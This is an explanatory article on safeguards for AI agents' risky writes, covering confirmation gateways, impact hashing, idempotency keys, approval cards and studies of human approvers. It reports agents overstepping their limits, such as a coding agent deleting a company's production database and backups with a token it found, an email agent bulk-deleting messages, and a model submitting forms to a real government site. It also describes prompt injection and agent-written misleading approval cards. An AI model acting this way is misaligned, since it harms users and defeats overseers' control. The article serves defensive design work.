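# Safeguards for high-risk writes by AI agents: step-up confirmation, preflight impact hashing and idempotency keys

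## Unintended writes by agents and three ways to limit them

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, containing a tool's name and arguments, that another program carries out. Many tool calls only read data. A write is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, for example by making a payment, deleting data, sending an email or changing a setting on a production server.

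Three safeguards limit the damage when a write goes wrong. Step-up confirmation requires extra approval for a specific risky write, even if the agent already has the access to make it. Preflight impact hashing works out what the write would change, hashes the result, and checks the hash again at execution. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with the write so that the service performs it at most once, even if the request arrives several times. Each safeguard addresses a different fault, so a system that uses only one can still fail in the ways the other two cover.

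### How a write comes about

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The model reads the request and the rest of its context (earlier messages, files, search results) and produces a tool call with a payee, an amount and an account. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split this step into stages, in which the request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation that may differ materially from what the user wrote. The agent runtime is the software around the model that passes on its tool calls, retries them and pauses for approval. It sends the operation across the network to a service, here the bank, which executes it, stores the result and replies. The runtime hands the reply to the model, which picks the next step.

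No single stage can verify every aspect of a write. The runtime can check that the call is well formed, and the bank can check that the credentials are valid, but neither check shows that the user wanted this payment.

A side effect is anything a call changes apart from returning an answer. Some side effects don't appear in the call itself, because a database can have a trigger, a stored rule that makes one change set off another. A write is reversible if someone can undo it afterwards, which in practice means within a limited time and with some effort or expense. For example, a file in the trash can be recovered until the trash is emptied, but an email can't be recalled once it has left the organization.

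### Four failures

In the simplest failure, the agent takes the wrong action, such as sending a reply to the landlord when the user asked only for a draft. The model may have misread the request, or it may have followed a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted in a web page, an incoming email or other material and that the model follows as though the user had written it.

The right action can also have a larger effect than anyone expected. For example, an agent cancels Thursday's meeting as the user wanted, but the meeting belongs to a weekly series, and the calendar service removes the whole series and notifies forty people.

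A write can also become unintended after the user approves it, if the data changes before the agent acts. For example, a user approves emptying a folder of old drafts, but a colleague saves a signed contract there before the agent empties it.

Finally, a write can happen twice. For example, an agent pays an electricity bill and the bank executes the payment, but the bank's reply is lost, so the runtime sends the request again. Both requests look valid to the bank, so it executes the payment a second time.

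*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how three of these faults can arise from a single invoice update. An application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. In one variant, the vendor is added to a blocklist after the approval; in another, a database trigger adds a notification that nobody approved; in a third, a payment request goes out but no response comes back. If each call is judged on its own, every variant looks approved, successful or at least dispatched. The paper's system checks the execution against the approved outcome, which it takes as given, so it can't detect a wrong action that the application has approved, such as marking the wrong invoice as paid.

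### Which safeguard acts on which failure

The table below uses a few more terms. The approver is the person or automated reviewer who accepts or refuses a held write, and the approval card is the description of the write that the approver reads. A preflight works out what a write would do without performing it, for example through a dry run. It produces an impact record, which lists what would change, how much would change, and the state the preflight used to compute this.

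A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any length. The same data always produce the same hash, and in practice different data produce different hashes. The impact digest is the hash of the impact record. If a fresh preflight just before execution produces a different digest, the expected effect has changed and the write should stop.

| Failure | Step-up confirmation | Preflight impact hashing | Idempotency key |
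|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Acts: the approver can refuse | Leaves it untouched, except that it can give the approver better facts | Leaves it untouched: the unwanted write happens once |
| Larger effect than expected | Acts only if the approval card shows the effect as well as the call | Acts, as far as the preflight can predict the effect | Leaves it untouched |
| State has changed | Leaves it untouched; waiting for the approver gives the state more time to change | Acts: the digest no longer matches | Leaves it untouched |
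| Carried out twice | Mostly leaves it untouched: several attempts can follow one approval | Acts only if the first attempt already shows in the state at the second check | Acts, if every attempt carries the same key and the service honors it |

Hashing alone doesn't stop an agent from taking the wrong action, because a matching digest only establishes that the effect is the one the preflight predicted. An unwanted deletion that goes exactly as predicted passes the check, so an approver or a policy has to refuse it. An approver who sees only a command and a volume number has little to judge by, so what confirmation catches depends a good deal on what the preflight has put on the confirmation card.

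### What people call them

Confirmation and idempotency keys are established terms. "Step-up" comes from authentication, where a bank asks for further proof of identity only when a transaction is risky. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of run-time approval. Payment interfaces have used idempotency keys under that name for years.

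Hashing the expected effect has no settled name, and the existing names cover somewhat different things. Kodathala and colleagues use "effect binding" for a design in which a gateway rewrites the tool call in a standard form, the "effect descriptor", and the approval holds only for the hash of that form. Despite the name, this hash covers the call and its arguments, so it is a request digest, and the trigger on invoice 4711 would not change it. Microsoft calls a closely related design "action-bound approval".

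The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* uses the phrase "digest-bound approval of a prepared intent". The digest covers targets, values, timing and preconditions, such as no student having attempted the quiz yet, and the program checks those preconditions again right before execution. This comes closer to hashing the effect, but it still depends on someone having listed the right preconditions.

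Zhang and colleagues describe an "Effect Manifest", which states the permitted changes in advance, and an "Effect Commit Contract", under which the runtime compares the permitted changes with those it observes and decides whether to keep them. On a suitable database, the runtime can do this while the transaction is still open and roll everything back if there is a mismatch. Wu and colleagues use "Execution Release Contract" for an object that ties a decision to one exact operation and to the policies, evidence and context behind it. These ideas are related but not interchangeable, and each can detect changes only in what its hash or comparison covers. For example, a hash of the arguments detects a changed payee, but a record of the folder is needed to detect changes to the folder.

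### The deletion at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a single call deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups at the cloud provider Railway in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who made the case public, said that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

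In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call the operation that deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to the entire account, the broadest of Railway's four access levels. Railway's interface authenticated the request and ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any script.

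No one had told the agent to delete a database. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) relays Crane's explanation that during a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the volume to get around the problem. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources, but Railway's account does not include such a command.

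The deletion was therefore a wrong action that also had a larger effect than expected. In the explanation that Business Today reproduces, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. A model's account of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output, but the deletion did reach far beyond the staging task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports, based on Crane's posts, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

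Railway later restored the database, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* had earlier reported that months of data could not be fully recovered. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

A confirmation step could have shown a person the words "production volume". A preflight check could have listed the live database and the backups among the data to be deleted. An idempotency key would not have helped, because the call was sent once and ran once. Railway instead made deletions reversible by having its API delay every one by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This approach doesn't require predicting a write's effects or having someone approve it, but it only works for writes that the service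 can delay or undo.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The PocketOS agent had a rule that, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a version-control program, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule protected the volume only if the model extended it, as a sensible reader would. The model did not, and the call went through. An instruction such as "Ask before anything risky" depends even more on the model, which must judge both what counts as risky and whether to ask. Without a separate check, the runtime forwards the call whatever the model concludes.

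An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw began bulk-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting on her email. Her session had grown so long that the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue said she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

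An agent can also make an unintended write without losing an instruction. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* explains that the task was to fill in a practice form, and that when the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the form there.

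Individual cases don't show how often agents exceed their authorization. The closest thing to a rate comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and ran four models on them in three runtimes, at two levels of reasoning effort. Their test environment deliberately left the unauthorized action technically possible, so the runs measure how far the user's wording alone restrains an agent. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), so even a perfect defense against injection would leave much of the problem.

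Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. The tasks derive from known failures and put the agent under pressure, so the 19.2% rate is not an estimate for everyday use. It is still far too high to rely on an instruction in a prompt to prevent overstepping.

Enforcement therefore belongs in a gateway, a component outside the agent's control through which every guarded write must pass. Wu and colleagues define the "execution boundary" as the last point at which a proposed action can be denied before it has an outside effect. They adopt the principle that the deciding mechanism must be outside the authority of whatever it governs from older work on security monitors. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also places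 the check at the gateway, before the agent can execute. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) treats even the agent's references to approvals as untrusted input. A gateway that follows this rule checks its own records for an approval instead of relying on the agent's claim that one exists.

A gateway can't limit writes that bypass it, and whether every route passes through it depends on how each company has set up its systems. The UT Austin lecture warns that a runtime's permission prompts cover only the tool calls that the runtime can detect, so a program that contacts a service directly never triggers them. The agent at PocketOS contacted a service directly in this way, using a token it found in a file. That token would have bypassed a gateway guarding Railway's deletion operation, so the credentials for a guarded write must be stored in the gateway and nowhere the agent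 can read them.

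## How step-up confirmation works

### The precedent in payments

A bank may require a step-up check, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, before a payment to a new payee. The check only helps if someone who has stolen the login can't get past it by the same method. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a victim who types a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page. The phisher then has both, so the code adds no protection against this attack.

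The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets authentication requirements for payment providers. The payer must supply at least two elements, drawn from what they know, what they have and what they are, and a breach of one element must not make the others unreliable. Together the elements produce an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the provider must block the action at least temporarily.

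For remote payments, the regulation also requires dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. If a payer confirms €480 to a plumber and malware then swaps in another account, the code no longer works. The provider must also protect what the payer sees against tampering, because malware could otherwise display one payee while the code approves a payment to another. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

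The amount and payee are most of what matters about a payment, but in an email the body, the attachments and every copied recipient matter too. An approval for an agent's write therefore has to cover all the arguments of the call. Kodathala and colleagues combine the two banking lessons into one test for agents. An approval protects a write only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is bound to exactly the action that executes.

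### One held write, step by step

Suppose an agent requests a €480 payment to a plumber. The gateway computes the request digest, a hash of the call and its arguments, and checks the call against a policy. The policy returns "allow", which lets the payment through at once, "deny", which stops it, or "challenge", which holds it for an approver. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed rules for this decision, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model into rating the payment as low-risk.

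Kodathala and colleagues describe a reference gateway they built, called ASU (Agent Step-Up). After a challenge, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an opaque approval identifier. The agent does not receive the approval card or the data that the approver will sign, so it cannot alter them.

The gateway then renders the card from the stored call and sends it directly to the approver's phone. The card's title lists every recipient, the values appear in quotation marks with their types, and the agent's own explanation is in a collapsed box labeled "untrusted". AWS gives that explanation more weight and considers it a design mistake to show the proposed action without the agent's reasoning. A card can satisfy both approaches if it visibly separates the reasoning from the facts that the gateway computed.

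The approver also needs to know what the approved action would do. *User authorized actions* (2025), from AWS's Cloudscape Design System, advises designers to list the affected resources by their unique identifiers and state whether the change can be reversed. The open-source tool in Bernstein's *Approval cards* includes its "irreversible" warning in the data it hashes for the card, so removing the warning would change the hash.

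To approve the payment, the person unlocks a passkey, a private key held on the phone, and the phone signs a value that the gateway has computed:

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

H is a hash function, tag is a fixed label for ASU approvals, h is the request digest, and id is the approval identifier. The nonce n is a random value that the gateway never reuses, and g is the digest of a standing grant, or null if the approver hasn't given one. The signature is therefore tied to this specific payment and approval. The gateway verifies it with the person's public key, checks that it came through the expected web page, and stores it as a receipt.

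When the agent retries with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as consumed and executes the call it stored. If the agent resends the arguments with the amount changed to €4,800, the digests differ, and the gateway returns an error without paying anything. Released software often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could measure how approvals were bound to calls in eight of them. In four of those eight, the call could still change after the approval.

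The gateway has to check and consume the approval in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the agent's retry that arrive at the same moment could both find it unused. In five of the audited runtimes, one approval could take effect twice because it had no nonce or expiry of its own. Even a single-use approval doesn't stop the network from delivering the gateway's request to the bank twice, so the idempotency key has to handle those duplicates.

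An unused approval should expire. In the UT Austin lecture's example code, each approval lasts fifteen minutes. The accompanying advice is to prepare a new request if the facts have changed, and never to extend the old approval to cover the new ones.

ASU can also let the service execute the request. In that mode, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token that contains the request digest, the intended service, an expiry and a unique number. This works only if the service checks all four and refuses any token it has already received.

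The system should record the decision before the write runs. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the content management system's project, describes an earlier design in which the software logged a warning and carried on if it failed to save an approval. An agent could therefore make a destructive change with no record of who had approved it. The revised design stops if it can't save the record.

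### Refusal, timeout and an absent approver

A refusal should end the request permanently. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not yet a standard, makes an authorization permanently unusable once someone has refused it. An agent can still open a new request for the same thing, so ASU locks the requester out after three denials. A person may refuse because they want to do the job themselves, and Cloudscape Design System recommends giving them instructions for doing it manually.

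The system must also treat silence as a refusal, or the agent could get any write through by asking while the approver is asleep. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the system can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back to a safe default, which typically means blocking the write. Without a time limit, the agent's run stalls until somebody notices. On AWS's AgentCore Runtime, a program that stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer also loses its session after 15 minutes.

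How long to wait for confirmation depends on who is expected to answer. In Auth0's *User authorization with CIBA*, a request expires after 300 seconds unless the developer chooses a shorter time. Five minutes is enough for someone holding their phone, but not when an agent works overnight and the office opens at nine. AWS describes approvals that can take hours. The longer a write waits, the more it needs a fresh preflight.

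If a confirmation request meant for an absent manager goes to a junior colleague instead, that colleague could release a payment that they have no right to make themselves. TYPO3's *ADR-133* prevents this by letting people release only those writes that they could run under their own account. The software refuses approvals from deleted or disabled accounts, and it lets an automated service account release read-only steps but no writes. Under the IETF draft, whoever initiates an action may not approve it.

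### Four approval channels

An approval is evidence that someone agreed to something, and the strength of that evidence depends on the channel it came through. The table lists four common channels, on the assumption that the approver answers honestly.

| Channel | What an approval proves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Someone with access to the chat typed it | The runtime, from its own transcript |
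| Trusted prompt on the agent's machine | Someone at the machine accepted the displayed call, if the agent controls neither the screen nor the input | The software that displayed the prompt |
| Push approval through an identity provider | The user of an enrolled device accepted the request as the device displayed it | The identity provider, and services that trust its tokens |
| Passkey signature on a second device | The user's key signed this exact request digest | Anyone with the public key |

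A "yes" in the chat is the easiest form of confirmation to build, but it gives the weakest evidence of approval. The agent writes the question, so the user may be agreeing to a description that doesn't match the call. The answer may also come from the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues cite the red-team study *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner.

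With a trusted prompt, separate code draws the card from the stored call, and the agent can't change the wording. A dialog box in an assistant's window is a trusted prompt only if such code fills in the text. If the agent fills it in, the dialog is no safer than a question in chat. A trusted prompt still runs on the same machine as the agent, so anyone who takes over the machine can also take over the prompt. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a trusted prompt did as well as a phone in almost every scenario, but none of the experiments compromised the machine's display, so they couldn't have shown the advantage of a second device.

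Push approvals use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets a program request a user's consent on a separate device. *Asynchronous authorization*, from the identity provider Auth0, explains how this works for agents. The agent's backend sends a request to Auth0 and receives a request identifier. Auth0 then notifies the user's phone while the backend polls for a response. If the user approves the request, the next poll returns an access token that the agent can use to complete the action. If the user rejects the request, it returns an error.

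What the user sees depends on an optional extension, Rich Authorization Requests. With it, the backend sends a structured description of the transaction, and the phone can show "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp". Without it, the backend still has to supply a message of at most 64 characters. Auth0 can also ask for consent by email, but it recommends push notifications because email is more vulnerable to phishing.

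Kodathala and colleagues point to two weaknesses in using CIBA for this purpose. The requesting backend supplies the description, so the description is only as trustworthy as that backend, and anyone who holds the resulting bearer token can use it. The user's signature doesn't cover the details. A gateway could fix much of this by creating the CIBA request from the stored call, sending it itself, and keeping the token away from the agent. The user would then see the real call, but an outsider would still have to rely on Auth0 for confirmation that the user had approved it.

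A passkey signature lets others verify an approval without taking anyone's word for it. Passkeys follow the WebAuthn standard, in which a private key signs and the matching public key verifies, so the ability to check a signature doesn't let anyone forge one. If a company later disputes a payment, its bank or an auditor can check the receipt without access to the gateway. The IETF draft aims for a portable record of this kind, which a third party could use offline to confirm that an authorized person had approved a specific action exactly once. Its August 2026 version distinguishes this from ordinary logging because the record has to be verifiable outside the company and the runtime that produced it. By Kodathala and colleagues' reading, none of the ten runtimes they audited produces a record that a third party could verify.

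The phone's authenticator signs the value c but doesn't display what it stands for, so the person relies on the web page to show the right card. A receipt proves that the key signed a particular digest, but not that the person saw the matching payment.

### ASU, SUDP and ADR 0030

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that ASU combines existing ideas. Two earlier designs tied a fresh approval to the digest of one exact operation, although they started from different concerns.

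*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep passwords, API keys and other secrets away from agents. Agents usually hold a reusable key, so a single successful prompt injection can give an attacker lasting access to the account. In the paper's Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, a requester (normally the agent) proposes an operation, an authorizer (normally a person) approves it, and a custodian that holds the secret carries it out. The agent writes its call as usual but replaces the key with a reference that gives no access to anything. If PocketOS had enrolled its Railway token with a custodian and kept no other copy, the agent would have found only a reference.

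An operation in SUDP has three parts: what the custodian should do, who may carry it out and receive any result, and how long and how often the approval applies. The authorizer's device signs

β = H(label, r, H(o))

where o is the operation and r is a token that the custodian issues for this request and accepts only once. The custodian uses up r even when a later check fails, so nobody can try again with the same token. In the same step the device produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret. Someone who copies the custodian's stored data therefore can't read the secrets without the authorizer's device. This protection has an obvious limit, because an attacker who controls the custodian while it is carrying out an approved operation can read the secret at that moment.

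ASU's gateway holds the credentials for executing writes and doesn't encrypt them under the approver's key. It also relies on the computer it runs on being secure, so a break-in at the gateway would be more serious than the theft of SUDP's stored data. ASU specifies the approval step in more detail than SUDP, with rules for the card and limits on how often an agent may ask for approval. SUDP requires the authorizer's device to display the operation completely and faithfully, but leaves each deployment to work out how.

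Microsoft adopted the third design, Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030, in June 2026 for its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it hashes the whole action, uses up the approval at execution and refuses the write if a check fails. It also links each log entry to the previous one by a hash, so that later tampering is visible. Under this design, a language model's opinion can't count as human approval. Microsoft's (2026) announcement of the toolkit also lists approval workflows with quorum logic, which require a set number of approvers to agree to a write.

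When Kodathala and colleagues ran the Microsoft implementation, it rejected calls that had changed after approval, and they rated it the strongest third-party design they tested. But it doesn't collect a signature from the approver, so an outsider can use its log to confirm that an approval was recorded but not who gave it. The design also leaves the card, the approval channel and any limit on the number of requests to the software around it. Two companies could adopt ADR 0030 and end up with very different protection, one showing a trusted card on a phone and the other asking a question in the agent's chat.

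Step-up confirmation adds very little computing time. On an Apple laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call and reply to the agent, and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey approval, over 300 runs of each. These figures exclude network delays and the time a person needs to decide. Yu and colleagues measured 1.21 milliseconds for a complete SUDP call, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with an ordinary key, with both programs on one machine and a software stand-in for the authenticator. An approver who spends twenty seconds reading a card takes several thousand times as long as either protocol.

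### The formal proof and its assumptions

Testing can show only that a gateway resists the attacks someone thought to try. Kodathala and colleagues also modeled ASU in Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs or counterexamples for security protocols. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send any message, in an unlimited number of sessions.

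The researchers wrote 53 lemmas, which are precise statements about what can or can't happen, and Tamarin returned the expected verdict on all of them. Some lemmas cover weaker designs and versions of ASU with an assumption removed, where the expected verdict was often that the property fails, so the result doesn't amount to 53 proven safety properties of ASU. When the researchers stopped ASU from consuming approvals, for example, single use failed and the other main properties held. When they replaced the passkey with a secret key shared between the approver and the gateway, the only property lost was that an approval could be proved to outsiders, since anyone able to check such an approval could also have made it.

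The main result is that if a write executes under an approval, the person approved that write beforehand. It rests on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Enrollment is closed, meaning that only the person who holds the device can register a user's first passkey.
- The page that shows the card is honest and displays the same write that the device is about to sign.

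Any one of three problems can defeat step-up confirmation. An approver who believes the agent's explanation can approve a write they never wanted. An agent that could register its own passkey could approve its own writes, and a confirmation page could show one write and collect a signature for another.

Single use needs none of the three assumptions, because the gateway enforces it alone. Proving that a user's key signed a given digest requires only closed enrollment, so a receipt is still valid evidence of the signature even if the page showed misleading information. ASU requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, before it registers a first passkey. This keeps enrollment closed as long as the delivery is safe. No gateway can enforce the first assumption, because it concerns how people read.

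The model is also simpler than the software. It leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing grant allows to vary. It also assumes that different writes always produce different cards, which the researchers checked in the code with automated tests. Yu and colleagues give conventional written proofs for SUDP and leave a machine-checked analysis to future work. Their proofs make a similar assumption about the display, so both designs depend on an accurate card.

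### Standing grants

Users soon tire of confirming every write when many are nearly the same. A standing grant is an approval that also covers later, similar writes within stated limits. The EU payment regulation permits several comparable exceptions. A provider may skip full authentication for payees on a list the payer has created, but it must authenticate the payer when they create or change that list. It may also skip full authentication for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, after authenticating the first, and for remote payments of up to €30, provided that these have not exceeded €100 in total, or five in a row, since the last full authentication.

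ASU combines these kinds of limit. If the approver ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a grant from the approved call and includes the grant's digest in the value that the phone signs. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly lets it vary, and it can do so only for amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant also limits the number of uses and the total, has an expiry, and applies to one tool in one session. If the user approved the €480 payment this way, the agent could pay the same plumber again within these limits, but a payment to another account would produce a new card.

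Grants constrain free text the least. A grant for emails to one customer fixes the address and the length of the message, but the agent could still promise that customer a refund. A cautious policy would offer grants for messages only where a badly worded message would do little harm.

Other designs set different limits on reusing an approval. SUDP lets the authorizer allow a set number of uses or unlimited uses until the grant expires, with unlimited use suggested for low-risk repetition such as reading an inbox. OpenClaw's "allow always" option is narrower in one respect, since it applies only to the exact command in the same folder, according to Kodathala and colleagues' reading of its code. Auth0's implementation of CIBA doesn't allow reuse, because it treats every request as a new authorization and doesn't check existing grants.

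AWS advises tying each grant to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and letting people inspect and revoke it later. High-risk operations should either not qualify for grants or need confirming again at set intervals. AWS rejects wildcard grants, such as permission for all future deletions, because they remove human oversight from a whole class of writes. Even with a narrow grant, the person decides when creating it rather than at each use, so a mistake in that decision carries over to every later use.

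In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, grants helped or hurt depending on how carefully the approver read. An agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. When the simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, the attempt succeeded 20% of the time without grants and never with them, because the grant fixed the recipient and left nothing for the approver to overlook. When the approver often accepted cards unread, grants raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later writes. The approvers' error rates are assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

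ASU's default policy also tracks writes across all of a user's sessions. If there are more than five writes within ten minutes, or they total more than $200, the gateway requires a new confirmation, regardless of any grants the user has given.

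## What confirmation catches and what it asks of the approver

Binding an approval to the exact call guarantees that the payment someone approved is the payment that runs. It doesn't stop the approver from accepting a payment to the wrong account. Whether they notice the error depends partly on what the confirmation card shows and how many cards they have already read that day.

### What the card lets an approver notice

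Some deployed agents already send approvals to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues tested models as approvers. They chose 15 current models from nine vendors and wrote 34 requests. In 23 of the requests, the call did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for, such as paying a different account. The other 11 were harmless but had a feature that might arouse suspicion, such as a large amount that the user had requested.

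Each model read the user's task and one of three versions of the request: the agent's own description, an approval card rendered from the call with the agent's explanation marked as untrusted, or the same card without the explanation. Every model judged each version four times, which gave 6,120 decisions.

The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. No model refused more than 52% from the description or fewer than 90% from the card. Often the description didn't contain the evidence. For example, one harmful request and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the descriptions alone. On the card, the models had the most trouble with false values that looked plausible, though they still refused 88% of those.

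The card also led to wrongful refusals. The models accepted every harmless request when they read the description, but refused 16% when they read the card. Many message bodies in the test were filled with placeholder text, which the card displayed and the description didn't. In 88 of the 103 wrongful refusals, the model objected to this text, for example because the agent seemed about to send it in place of the report. Without those 88, the rate falls to about 2%. The placeholders could have inflated the catch rate too, but it would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. A card that shows more gives the approver more to object to, so a gateway should display an email's body the way the user expects to see it.

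The researchers also replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert an agent from its task. They combined user tasks with planted instructions into 609 pairs and sent the harmful calls through the gateway with a false description claiming that the agent was doing what the user had asked. A simulated approver compared the card with the user's task. Harmful actions succeeded 54% of the time with an agent-written card and 3% with a rendered one. The 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

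That approver was a program that compared the whole card with the expected one and never missed a difference, which no person could match. A second simulated approver believed any of the agent's words shown on the card. With this approver, harmful actions succeeded 54% of the time whether the card was rendered or written by the agent. Removing the agent's explanation from the rendered card reduced this to 5%. The 15 language models did not behave like the trusting approver, since removing the explanation changed at most 2 of each model's 34 decisions. AWS's advice to show the agent's reasoning is therefore safe for some approvers and dangerous for others, and these experiments can't show which group people belong to.

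Leaving facts off the card also had a drawback, because more harmful actions succeeded. With honest descriptions and a simulated approver who sometimes missed a difference, harmful actions succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The harm in an unwanted email, for example, may be in the text even when the recipient is ordinary.

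A confirmation card on a phone gave the same result as one on the agent's own machine in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 comparisons from a separate set of scripted attacks. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants, which helped the attentive simulated approver and hurt the careless one. The tests could not show any other benefit from a second device, because the simulated attacker never took over the machine's display and both versions showed the same accurate card.

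All of these approvers were language models or programs with assumed error rates. The results show what can be noticed from a card, but people may notice much less.

### How often people refuse

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

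A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect approver accepts 97. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they don't approve everything. But users can reject a plan because they disagree about how to do the work, without having spotted any danger. A test of whether users are paying attention needs a prompt that everyone should refuse.

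Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding a real production database may well do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for the prompts to be dependable protection.

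People did better in a study with shorter sessions and plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of those the task required.

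Participants may have welcomed some of the actions that the study counted as overreach. Of these 34, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would appreciate. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve, not necessarily the same people, let it read private messages. These actions are harder to explain as welcome help. The study involved no real money or data, so participants may have been more permissive than they would be with their own accounts.

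The two studies differed in their participants, tasks and number of prompts as well as in their wording, so the difference between 13.6% and 59.6% can't establish that plain wording helps people catch unwanted actions.

### Habituation

People respond less to a warning each time they see it without consequences. Approvers develop this habituation from harmless prompts, because approving has been the right answer every time so far. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compare agent prompts with browser warnings about insecure connections, which users have clicked through more than 90% of the time. They note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and outside call.

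Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who clicked quickly could also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Developers describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true shares of skimmers and default approvers are probably higher.

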